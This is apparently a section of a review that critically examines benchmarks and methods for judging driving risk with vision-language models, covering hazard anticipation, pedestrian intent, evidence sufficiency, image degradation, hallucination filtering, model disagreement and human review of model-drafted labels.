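### Spotting a crash before it happens

Video supplies some of the missing motion. In *RiskCueBench*, Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs could recognise danger from the moments before an incident. Their 1,648 videos cover protests, arson, ship collisions and driving, including 502 driving clips. They sought out videos on which five VLMs disagreed, so the test is harder than one using ordinary dashcam footage.

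For each crash, annotators marked the first visible sign of danger and the moment the accident began. The models received only the footage between these two points, which lasted 1.4 s on average. For the 250 clips without a crash, annotators marked a stretch of normal driving, on average 3.5 s long. The models then had to classify each clip as showing a risk or not.

Luo and colleagues score the answers mainly by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of risky clips that the model catches. F1 doesn't count safe clips that are correctly identified, so a program that always answers "risk" scores surprisingly well, even though its balanced accuracy is only 0.50.

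| Driving clips | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Always answering "risk" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MiMo-RL | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Video-LLaVA | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Gemini's small lead over the constant answer may not be real, because the published accuracy (64%) and the share of safe clips it correctly labelled safe (58%) imply an F1 of at most 0.67. These figures also imply that it missed roughly 30% of the crashes and gave a false alarm on 42% of the safe clips, which is better than guessing but well below the human score.

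Frame order made almost no difference to the models' scores. Playing the frames backwards or shuffling them changed the average F1 on driving clips by about 0.01, and the models scored slightly higher on the last frame alone than on the whole clip (0.61 against 0.60). But Luo and colleagues sampled one frame per second in the main test, so a typical crash clip supplied only one or two frames, leaving little order to change. When they repeated the driving test at ten frames per second, scores rose by only about 0.01 and frame order still made as little difference. This second result is much stronger evidence that the models were judging from striking single images rather than from movement.

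Luo and colleagues then read through 336 of Gemini's wrong answers from all four kinds of incident. In 57.1% of them the model had missed or misread something visible, and in 19.3% it had drawn the wrong conclusion from what it had seen (some answers had both faults). The driving examples include several of the errors that matter most in a warning system:

- A car slid out of control on snow. Gemini described a routine city junction with a yellow taxi.
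- A white car braked suddenly in front of the ego vehicle. Gemini noticed the braking but answered that there was no risk, because no crash was visible.
- The ego vehicle changed lanes normally. Gemini predicted danger from a slippery road or bad weather, neither of which the clip showed.

The models that reasoned at length did not do reliably better. Answers in which a model corrected itself, with words such as "wait" or "actually", were 15 to 26 percentage points less accurate than the others. Luo and colleagues conclude that overthinking does harm, but difficult clips would produce both more hesitation and more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that overthinking caused the mistakes.

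### Intent and the right response

A driver who knows that a pedestrian intends to cross has more time to react than one who waits for the first step. Before VLMs, researchers mostly treated whether a pedestrian intends to cross as a yes-or-no question. Godbole and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 79% for an older kind of neural network on PIE, a dataset of more than six hours of driving footage.

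In their own test, the model instead has to give a direction, which is one of nine combinations of sideways movement and movement towards or away from the ego vehicle. The reference labels come from video, but the model gets a single image, so it has to infer the direction from cues such as posture and position on the road.

Godbole and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models. They also tested a method that splits the task into steps. A vision-language model (VLM) first lists the objects in the scene and how they relate to each other, then predicts each person's movement. GPT-4o uses the result to judge the risk and suggest an action. The researchers found that this method predicted both intent and risk better than asking a VLM directly.

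These scores are an uncertain guide to safety. Because 97% of the scenes are risky, a model that always answered "yes" to the risk question would earn an F1 of 0.985, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Cyclists make up 369 of the 9,606 labelled road users, so a model could be wrong about every cyclist and lose less than four points of accuracy. The suggested actions are free text, and the researchers score them by their similarity to a reference answer, so a suggestion that gets only the crucial word wrong can still score well.

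Most later tests are again about whether a pedestrian will cross. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict this from video, without special training. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025), the models receive 16 frames, with a red box around the pedestrian, and predict the next 16. At 30 frames per second, each set of 16 frames lasts about half a second. The fastest human brake reactions take about 0.7 s, so even a perfect prediction would come too late for a driver to start braking before the pedestrian moved.

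*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) extends the prediction to one second. It uses first-person virtual-reality recordings of pedestrians walking among automated shuttles. A program labels each of 6,047 samples "cross" or "yield" according to how long the pedestrian's speed stays above a threshold during the following second. Somebody who has decided to cross but hesitates may therefore be labeled "yield". Like the direction labels, these labels record what people did, and nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended.

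Predicting intent is useful only if it leads to the right response. *DriveSafe* (Artham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose that response, using DRAMA, the Tokyo footage from which Godbole and colleagues also drew their scenes. Reviewers checked the test set by hand and linked each risk to a category of advice, such as "stop", "slow down" or "yield". Three general-purpose models chose the right category only 13% to 19% of the time. The paper's own system, which adds information about lanes, movement and depth, chose correctly 23.5% of the time without training and 52.9% with training.

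The trained system may have improved largely by learning which answer is most common. Artham and colleagues also report an F1 score, weighted by category size, of 37.2%. A program that always gave the same answer and was right in 52.9% of cases would score 36.5%. About 60% of the published keyword counts belong to "stop", which also suggests this explanation.

Some of the categories are also hard to defend. The researchers' rules call for stopping in "traffic congestion" but slowing down in "heavy traffic", so a model that sensibly advises a driver to slow down for congestion is marked wrong.

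### Disagreement between the people who label

Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote the instructions for their annotators. In one clip, a car drifted gradually towards the next lane. The three researchers disagreed about whether the danger signal began with the first small deviation or only when the car came close to the car beside it. They settled on the earliest point at which a reasonable observer could see that an incident had become more likely.

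The dispute over where clips should start did not affect whether the cars collided, but it did affect the footage the models would receive. A later start gives a model a shorter clip with more obvious signs of a collision. Crash clips last 1.4 s on average, so moving the start by even half a second would change the test considerably.

People applied the rule consistently once they had agreed on it. The researchers reached 96% consensus on their first 60 videos. Two students with three hours' training then matched the researchers on every yes-or-no label in 20 videos, and marked the start and end of the signal within four frames of the researchers' marks on average. For the full set, Luo and colleagues hired only online workers who had agreed with the experts on more than 98% of the yes-or-no labels in a qualifying round. These results are good evidence that people can learn the rule, but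 weaker evidence that ordinary drivers would become worried at the same moment, particularly as the annotators also marked the accident itself and so knew how each clip ended.

Al Maruf and colleagues have no comparable figure for agreement, and each of their two reviewers also reviewed the 125 pictures they had labelled themselves. Without such a figure, InternVL's 61.2% for severity is hard to interpret. The model is nearly as consistent with the labels as a person would be if two careful people would choose the same grade for only 65% of the pictures, but far behind if they would agree on 95%. Having a second person independently label even 100 of the pictures would give a useful estimate of agreement.

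Some of the models' answers would be uninformative under any reasonable set of human labels. Qwen chose the same category for 85% of the pictures, and MiniCPM never answered "none" to the timing question, even for the 55 scenes without a major hazard.

Adding more labellers cancels out individual quirks, so the average of 650 ratings in Driessen and colleagues' study is very stable, but it doesn't correct misjudgements that most people share. If people generally underrate the danger of driving fast on an open road, a model that matched their ratings perfectly would underrate it too.

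## Controlled experiments on invented hazards, missed road users and unstable answers

Scoring a model against reference labels shows how often it is wrong but seldom why. A controlled experiment keeps the scene fixed and changes one thing, such as the evidence provided or the model used. This can show whether an answer depended on the evidence. Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose some errors in unlabelled scenes.

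### Taking evidence away

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked models two versions of each question. One version included all the pictures needed to answer it. The other lacked something essential, so the right response was to abstain. For example, a question about whether a car is moving came with pictures from several moments in one version and from a single moment in the other. A model that answers "moving" both times is guessing the second time, even if it is right.

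The DriveAnswer dataset has 20,151 questions about scenes from nuScenes. The results in the table come from 2,830 questions held out from training. Most of the questions cover where road users are, whether they are moving and how their positions change. In others, a second camera or an image from a nearby moment supplies information missing from the first image. The missing evidence is often subtle. In about 60% of the reduced versions, every road user in the question is still visible. A reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the reduced version was insufficient for 117 of them.

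| Model | Correct with full evidence | Abstained despite full evidence | Answered anyway with evidence removed | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 6.5% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 11.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 13.2% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 17.4% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 6.6% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

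All five are fairly small open models, and larger ones may abstain more sensibly. The figures in the last column are lower than expected from the other columns. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 55% of the time and abstained correctly 49% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would have been right on both versions of about 27% of the questions, but it was right on both for only 17%.

The gap arose because Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions depended heavily on the type of question. On questions about motion, it was right 83.2% of the time with full evidence, but right on both the full and reduced versions only 1.1% of the time. When shown a single moment, it almost always said whether a vehicle was moving or stationary instead of abstaining. On questions that needed a second camera, it correctly abstained without that camera on every question it answered correctly with full evidence.

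Guessing from one picture whether a car is moving is sometimes reasonable, since most drivers would assume that a car in a row along the kerb is parked. But a program that turns a model's answer into a risk grade cannot distinguish a guess from an observation, and a wrong guess about motion also makes any estimate of time to collision wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around each road user that mattered. For 21.6% of the questions, Gemma-4-12B answered both versions correctly and found every relevant road user. Three of the other models placed almost no boxes correctly, although they could usually tell whether an object was present. As with the zeros in *NuRisk*, this may be because the models answered in a format that the scoring program was not written to handle.

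Training on pairs of full and reduced versions cut Gemma-4-12B's unsupported answers from 30.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 50.7% to 1.7%. This is good evidence that models of this size can learn to abstain, but weaker evidence that they learned to judge what they could see. The reduced version of a motion question has fewer moments than the full one, so a model could do well on those questions by abstaining whenever it receives only one moment. A harder test would keep the number of pictures the same and hide the cyclist behind a van in all of them.

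### Glare, fog and a dirty lens

Bad weather and dirt can partly hide the evidence in a picture. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches to driving pictures and compared the answers with those for the clean originals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,117 questions about the objects in nuScenes scenes, such as how many there are and what they are doing.

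| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Blurred patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

Glare did the most harm to the three general-purpose models that ranked highest. DriveFusionQA-4B, which its developers trained for driving questions, scored slightly higher with every kind of image damage than with undamaged images. The gains are small enough to be chance, but the model probably made little use of the images, since its score didn't fall even when fog hid half the picture.

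For a warning system, it also matters whether the model becomes less confident when it can see less. With glare, Qwen3.5-9B was right much less often than on clean pictures but no less confident. The study measures the average gap between a model's stated probability of being right and its actual success rate. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was 49.5 percentage points on clean pictures and 63.4 with glare. Nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence, so adding it to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 92% on clean pictures and 93% with glare.

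Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a separate uncertainty score could identify wrong answers. They report the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Glare lowered this figure from 67.0% to 60.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 64.7% to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

On questions from French driving theory tests, the figure never exceeded 57.3% for any model, even with clean pictures. A system that sent only the least certain answers to a human reviewer would therefore catch few more errors than one that chose answers for review at random. Damage to the pictures changed accuracy by no more than 2.2 points. Knowledge of driving rules may be enough to answer some of the questions, and the models were already wrong about half the time without the damage.

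The team tried a remedy that uses the model's own attention to emphasise parts of the picture. It raised Alpamayo-1.5-10B's score on the nuScenes questions by 3 to 9 points, depending on the damage to the image, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by 1 to 4 points. This method can help a model use what is visible, but it can't reveal a pedestrian completely hidden by glare.

### Caution without knowing the danger

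Artificial fog is easy to control but may not look like real fog. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real rain, sleet, snow and fog, and some of normal weather. The models were given a camera picture and bird's-eye drawings of the lidar and radar data, then asked more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four types of question.

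| Model | How well a sensor can see an object | Where the risk is | Cautious action | Whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 66.3 | 61.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognise the need for caution but often fail to identify what is risky. The second claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful because these questions were designed to reward cautious behaviour when visibility is poor. A model that always picked the most cautious option could score close to 100% without using any information about the scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 94% or 95% with each of five combinations of sensor inputs, which is consistent with choosing the cautious option regardless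 of input. In use, a model that did this would produce many false alarms.

The trained model's 99.0% score on paths probably overstates its ability to judge danger, because training barely improved its ability to locate the risk. The model may have learned to recognise some pattern that the unsafe paths share.

The claim that bad weather makes models worse at judging visibility is also weakly supported. GPT-5 was right 53.6% of the time in sleet but 39.6% in normal weather, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. In the published breakdown, two other models have identical figures for all five kinds of weather, which looks like a copying error.

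Three of the tested models also helped write the test questions. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B drafted them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined the drafts before people checked them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B had the best average scores on the three risk tasks among the models without special training. Helping to write the questions may have raised their scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, since InternVL3-38B also helped write them and located the risk only 42.9% of the time.

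### Finding the description with the fewest inventions

Nobody has a reference label for a new street. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compare several descriptions of the same scene instead. They assume that true details will recur across descriptions and invented ones will not. The method has six steps:

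1. One or more models write descriptions of the scene, covering vehicles, pedestrians, the road layout and possible hazards.
2. A language program turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The lists become the rows of a table, M.
4. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds patterns that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild the rows. The method keeps the fewest patterns that account for 95% of the table's total squared size. The rebuilt table, R, represents the consensus.
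5. Subtracting R from M leaves a table of residuals, E. The score of description *i* is the length of its row in E, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
6. The method selects the description with the lowest score.

The team tested this on 300 nuScenes pictures with three small models, and shrank the pictures to provoke more mistakes. GPT-4o then marked each sentence as accurate or hallucinated, using the dataset's object labels, and people checked the marks. The table gives the percentage of final descriptions without a hallucination.

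| Method | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 71 | 80 | 71 |
| Lowest score among ten from the same model | 78 | 81 | 73 |
| Debate led by this model | 82 | 79 | 81 |

When the ten descriptions came from all three models, the figure rose to 87%, which is 7 to 16 points higher than for a single description. The paper claims a 19% improvement over unfiltered output, but its tables don't support this. Going from 73% to 87% is a 19% relative gain, but 73% is Qwen2-VL-7B's score after filtering.

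In the debates, each model rewrote its description twice after reading the others. LLaVA's score fell slightly, and Long and colleagues suspect that models drop details to avoid disagreement. The new method was also faster, taking 0.84 seconds per scene compared with 1.7 to 2.6 for a debate.

Omissions are a serious problem here because the marking covers only details that a description invents or gets wrong. "Several cars are parked along the street" counts as perfect even if a child is standing in the road. In the paper's example, five of the ten descriptions mention a pedestrian, but the second-best score went to one that doesn't. If only one description mentions a cyclist behind a van, the method tends to reject it, because it differs from the others just as it would if the cyclist were invented. Fixed questions could at least get an answer from every model about whether a cyclist is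 present, and Jiang and colleagues compared such questions with free description in their trucking study.

The score can also miss a very strange description, so a low score doesn't always mean agreement. Suppose that nine descriptions are identical, the tenth has nothing in common with them, and all ten rows have the same length. One pattern rebuilds the nine identical rows and accounts for 90% of the total. To reach 95%, the method has to keep a second pattern, which rebuilds the tenth row perfectly. All ten descriptions then score zero. Descriptions of one street are rarely that different.

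### Why voting catches some errors and not others

The gain from mixing models depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In an invented example, three models assess 1,000 streets with no pedestrians, and each hallucinates a pedestrian on 100 of them. The system warns the driver if at least two models report a pedestrian. It gives 100 false warnings if all three models are wrong about the same streets, but none if no two models are wrong about the same street.

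| How the mistakes are related | False warnings from one model | False warnings after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 28 |
| Half shared by all three, half independent | 100 | 58 |
| All shared | 100 | 100 |

If the models' mistakes are independent, the chance that a given pair is wrong and the third model is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The three possible pairs bring this to 2.7%. The chance that all three are wrong adds 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%, or 28 streets. In the second row, 50 of each model's mistakes come from something every model gets wrong, such as a life-size figure on a poster, and the vote can't remove any of those.

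A majority vote can miss more road users than a single model does. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of detecting a half-hidden cyclist, independently of the others. At least two of them would detect the cyclist only 22% of the time. If any one detection were enough to warn the driver, the system would warn of the cyclist 66% of the time. But on the streets without pedestrians, the same rule would raise false warnings from 100 to 271 if the models' mistakes were independent.

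Models sometimes make the same error. All six models that Sreeram and colleagues tested described a reversing car as driving forwards, so a vote among them would have been wrong. In the low-rank test, single descriptions contained a hallucination 29%, 20% and 29% of the time. If those errors had been independent, at least one of the three descriptions would have been accurate for about 98% of the pictures. The method found an accurate description only 87% of the time, even with ten to choose from. Poor selection may explain some of the shortfall, but shared errors probably explain part of it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor debate can correct the error when all the models hallucinate the same object.

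### Asking a second agent to verify a hazard

*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model proposes hazards and others check them. The team used 200 short driving clips with unusual hazards, such as animals and debris.

One VLM looks at about 25 frames from each clip and lists the hazards in each. Its prompt calls for every hazard without mentioning that there may be none, which encourages invented hazards. GPT-4o-mini then ranks the results. A second VLM lists the objects on the road 20 times, and GPT-4o-mini picks the best list. Finally, GPT-4o-mini keeps the hazards that appear on both lists and identifies which of them are unusual.

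In this check, GPT-4o-mini compares two texts without access to the video. The check should remove a dog that only the first VLM invented, but it will also remove a real dog that the second VLM missed. If each VLM independently detected a real dog 80% of the time, the dog would be on both lists only 64% of the time.

The last check returns to the pictures, using a model called CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP compares the remaining labels with cut-outs of objects in the video. For each cut-out, the system accepts the labels with the top 10% of scores. Because the cut-off is relative, the best label passes even when it fits badly. For example, if "dog" were the only label left, the system would accept it for every cut-out.

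The system also ignores cut-outs less than 175 pixels wide or high. If a camera shows a 1 m wide object as 100 pixels wide at a distance of 10 m, a pedestrian half a metre wide would have to be within about 3 m to reach the minimum width, which is too close for a car at city speeds to stop in time.

Shriram and colleagues score how similar the output is in meaning to human descriptions of the hazards, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.39. They set 0.80 as the threshold for a successful detection but publish only the average, so the number of successes is unknown. Several clips produced no output, sometimes because the hazard was too small. A few of these omissions were reasonable, as in one clip where the debris lay on an exit ramp the driver didn't take.

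The study doesn't compare results with and without the checks, so it describes how such verification could work but gives no evidence of how many invented hazards it removes or how many real ones it loses. Measuring this would not require new recordings, because the first VLM's list is what the system would have reported without the checks.

### Asking the same model ten times

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show whether its answers are stable, without the need for a second model. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* used 200 pictures from the cars of elderly drivers in Japan. GPT-4o judged each picture ten times for traffic density, visibility at the intersection and whether a stop sign faced the driver. The two human raters were experienced drivers who worked independently.

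The researchers counted the pictures on which the two raters disagreed and the pictures on which the model changed its answer between runs. They suggest that the model often changed its answer where the raters disagreed. If so, unstable answers would be a useful sign of an ambiguous scene.

| Judgement | Raters differed | Model wavered | Both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 37 | 18 | 4 | 3.3 |
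| Visibility | 87 | 36 | 15 | 15.7 |
| Stop sign | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the overlap expected if disagreement between raters and inconsistency in the model's answers were unrelated. For visibility, the raters disagreed on 87 of the 200 pictures (43.5%), so by chance they should have disagreed on about 16 of the 36 pictures for which the model's answers varied. The actual overlaps are almost exactly what chance would produce, so these counts are no evidence that people and the model had difficulty with the same scenes.

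Flagging the pictures on which the model wavered would also miss most of its errors. With the most detailed prompt, the model's answers differed from a rater's 33% of the time on traffic density and 43% on visibility, but it wavered on only 9% and 18% of the pictures. Some disagreement over visibility is unavoidable, because no answer can match both raters when they differ, but much of it came from answers that the model gave all ten times.

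Stop signs are a clearer example because the raters almost always agreed about them (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, against 0.33 for visibility). The model recognised only 55% of the signs. The published rates imply that about 33 pictures had a sign and that the model missed roughly 15 of them in an average run. Its answers changed between runs on only nine pictures. If all these figures come from the same prompt, the model must have missed at least six of the same signs in every run.

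This steadiness is partly explained by the researchers' choice to keep the randomness of GPT-4o's output low, which makes the model repeat its most likely answer whether or not it is correct. More randomness would probably expose more doubtful answers, but it would also make each answer less reliable. Repeating the question also cannot reveal a stop sign that the model misses every time.

### Asking different models about the same scene

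Different models are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Carvalho and colleagues showed three models 16 scenes built from video, vehicle data, maps and weather reports, which their software combines into one record per second. A seven-second scene therefore has only about seven time steps, so a pedestrian's brief glance at the traffic could fall between two of them. The models received fixed instructions and had to answer with numbers from a closed list, so differences in wording can't explain why they disagreed.

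The models disagreed about how severe the risk was, how often to rate a scene high-risk, which evidence mattered, what caused the danger and even whether vulnerable road users were present. Carvalho and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement reflects ambiguity in the scenes and is not simply model failure. Some street scenes are ambiguous. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, and two careful drivers could rate the risk differently.

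But the experiment can't show whether the models disagreed because the scenes were ambiguous or because the models differed. Only one model received images, and a brake light or a turned head might have been obvious in the image but missing from the text. That model's higher severity ratings may also reflect how it uses the scale. If one model rates four scenes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6, they disagree about every scene but rank the four in the same order, so the disagreement comes from how they use the scale.

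Ambiguity is an especially weak explanation when models disagree about who is present, because the researchers chose these scenes for having people near the car. If one model reports a pedestrian and another reports none, the second model more likely missed a person. Calling that ambiguity could hide the kind of error that a safety check should catch.

The models also predate the study's publication in March 2026, and newer ones may agree more often. That would be an improvement only if it came from better answers, since models trained on similar data, or on each other's output, could agree by making the same mistakes.

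Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which scenes a person should look at first. If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, and finding such cases takes no reference labels. The scenes on which the models agree also need some checking, because any errors the models share will be there.

A better test of the ambiguity argument would give every model the same input, run each one several times and ask several people to rate the same scenes. If the scenes themselves cause the disagreement, people and models should disagree about the same ones. Sixteen scenes are too few to show this convincingly. For example, if people disagreed about four scenes and the models about eight, at least three of the four would be among the eight by chance 28% of the time.

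## Human review of generated assessments

Several driving datasets contain assessments that a language model drafted and people checked. A reviewer can catch errors that no formula covers, such as a false reason for a correct action. But reviewers see only the records somebody sends them, and the draft may influence their judgement.

### From draft to finished label

For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro score more than 100,000 clips for difficulty, from 1 to 10, using one front-camera picture per second. Experts then reviewed only the clips that scored 5 or more. They confirmed that 81.72% of these showed unusual situations that had changed the vehicle's behaviour, and discarded the rest. In the clips they kept, they marked the moment when a driving decision was needed.

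Gemini then drafted labels at five-second intervals around that moment. Each draft describes the scene, lists what constrains the vehicle, names an action, gives the reason in one sentence, and grades some alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. A suboptimal action needlessly reduces the safety margin, comfort or progress, while an unsafe one creates a concrete danger, such as a collision, or breaks a traffic rule.

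In one published example, the vehicle ahead is slowing down, and the finished label grades keeping the current speed as suboptimal. Suppose that Gemini's draft had graded it as safe. The label would have passed through these steps:

1. Gemini grades "maintain speed" as safe and gives a short reason, for example that the gap is large enough.
2. A first expert compares the draft with the layout of the scene, the traffic rules and the movements of other road users. She sees that the gap is closing and changes the grade to suboptimal.
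3. A second expert audits the corrected label, including the reason, which now has to change too.
4. If the grade is still unclear, perhaps because "unsafe" would be just as reasonable, the experts remove the case from the dataset. Otherwise the corrected label stays.

Removing unclear cases makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also makes the dataset easier than real traffic, where drivers also have to respond to borderline situations.

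### What the agreement figures measure

The experts agreed with 84.69% of Gemini's draft decision labels and 76.11% of its draft counterfactual labels, which grade actions the vehicle didn't take. They then corrected or removed the drafts they disagreed with, which should have improved the dataset, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the finished labels. Any error the experts overlooked also counts as agreement.

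The number of errors left after review therefore depends on how many the experts noticed. The table gives this number for 1,000 counterfactual drafts, of which the experts would have rejected 239. The figures use invented detection rates and assume that the experts never rejected a correct draft.

| Share of errors noticed | Errors in the drafts | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 266 | 27 |
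| 75% | 319 | 80 |
| 50% | 478 | 239 |

The first expert started from Gemini's draft, and the second started from a label that Gemini and the first expert had already shaped, so the figures don't measure agreement between independent reviewers either. Huang, Liu and colleagues warn against both interpretations.

The 81.72% covers only the clips Gemini selected, not the ones it passed over. If every confirmed clip went into the final dataset of 20,000, the experts saw about 24,500 clips, and nobody checked the other 75,000 or more. Gemini's instructions also called for a lower score when a hazard didn't affect the vehicle's behaviour, so a clip in which the driver failed to notice a child beside the road could score too low to reach a reviewer. This does little harm when collecting instructive clips, but it would be a serious flaw in a check for missed dangers.

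### Grading actions that never happened

Counterfactual labels may have had the lower agreement because a recording shows whether the vehicle braked, but not what would have happened if it had kept its speed. An expert has to imagine how the other drivers would have responded, and then decide where to draw the line between "suboptimal" and "unsafe". Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this line sometimes depends on how cautiously a vehicle ought to drive.

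Some of the difference may come from how they counted disagreements. One draft can grade several alternatives, and they don't specify whether a single wrong grade made the whole draft a disagreement. If it did, and each of a draft's four alternatives had a 93.4% chance of acceptance, the experts would accept only 76% of such drafts in full.

### Explanations written with hindsight

When Gemini drafted the decision labels, it had the path the vehicle took over the next five seconds, and its instructions ranked this path above every other input. If the pictures, traffic signals or map seemed to conflict with the path, Gemini had to interpret the scene so that the path made sense. For example, if a driver went through a light that had just turned red, a model following these instructions would try to justify driving on, and might describe the light as green.

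A reviewer who checks the signal should catch that mistake. A plausible but wrong reason is harder to catch, because the experts also compared the drafts with what the vehicle did. If the vehicle braked while a pedestrian was standing at the kerb, the pedestrian looks like the reason, even if the driver was braking for a pothole. Gemini's instructions restricted it to past and present observations when choosing the objects that mattered, but Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the vehicle braked can still influence the choice.

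A model on the road doesn't have the future path. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 54.9% of the multiple-choice driving questions correctly in the *nuReasoning* test. The 30-point difference is a good reason not to read 84.69% as an estimate of how often the model would choose well in traffic, but it doesn't measure the effect of hindsight, because the questions don't match the drafted labels one for one.

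### Expert review in K-Risk

Huang, Li and colleagues used expert review differently in K-Risk. Their experts checked the LLM's risk analyses for three things: whether the facts were correct, whether the analysis fitted the context, and whether the recommended action was valid. The team then used the findings to revise the prompt, adjust the risk reminders that the LLM receives with each event, and correct ambiguous descriptions. (A simulator tested the recommended actions separately.)

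Revising the prompt to fix errors found in review can be an efficient use of experts' time. If the LLM keeps confusing the vehicle ahead with the one behind, for instance, a better prompt can prevent the mistake in thousands of records that nobody has read. However, the revised prompt may cause new mistakes that don't appear in the records that prompted the revision, so experts would need to check a fresh sample to tell whether the labels had improved.

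The K-Risk paper gives no error rate, sample size or agreement figure for the expert review, so readers can't tell how many analyses the experts checked or how often they found errors. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest agreement between experts as a score for studies that use K-Risk to examine who was responsible for an event. The same measure would have been useful for their own labels.

### Do reviewers accept a model's mistakes?

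People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The driving experiments on anchoring concern the boxes annotators draw around objects in pictures, and these boxes are much simpler than written risk assessments.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that a detection program had drawn around objects. Each person corrected boxes in 15 pictures from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. Half the participants saw plain boxes. The others saw boxes coloured red where the program was uncertain of an object's edges and blue where it was certain. The table shows how well the boxes overlapped with carefully drawn reference boxes, where 100% is a perfect match.

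| Boxes | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The program's draft | 86.9% |
| After review, plain boxes | 88.28% |
| After review, coloured boxes | 88.98% |

The reviewers with plain boxes closed only about a tenth of the gap between the draft and a perfect match. They tended to adjust boxes that were already accurate and leave the uncertain ones alone. The colours directed reviewers to the uncertain boxes, but those reviewers also changed fewer of the blue ones. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that errors will survive if the program assigns high certainty to wrong boxes. Language models can also express high certainty in wrong answers, as the glare experiment showed.

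Nobody in this experiment drew boxes from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from seeing the draft. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested this kind of influence more directly by asking people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion had little or no effect on KITTI pictures, but a clear effect on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and on the kitchen objects in another collection, COCO. The KITTI result suggests that drafts have little influence on labels such as "car" or "cyclist", which people can usually settle by looking, but it is much weaker evidence about risk grades, which require judgement.

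*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, outside driving, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI system's suggestions but had written them by hand, with several kinds of deliberate error.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
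| Figure from the wrong cell of the table | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the written definitions | 31% |

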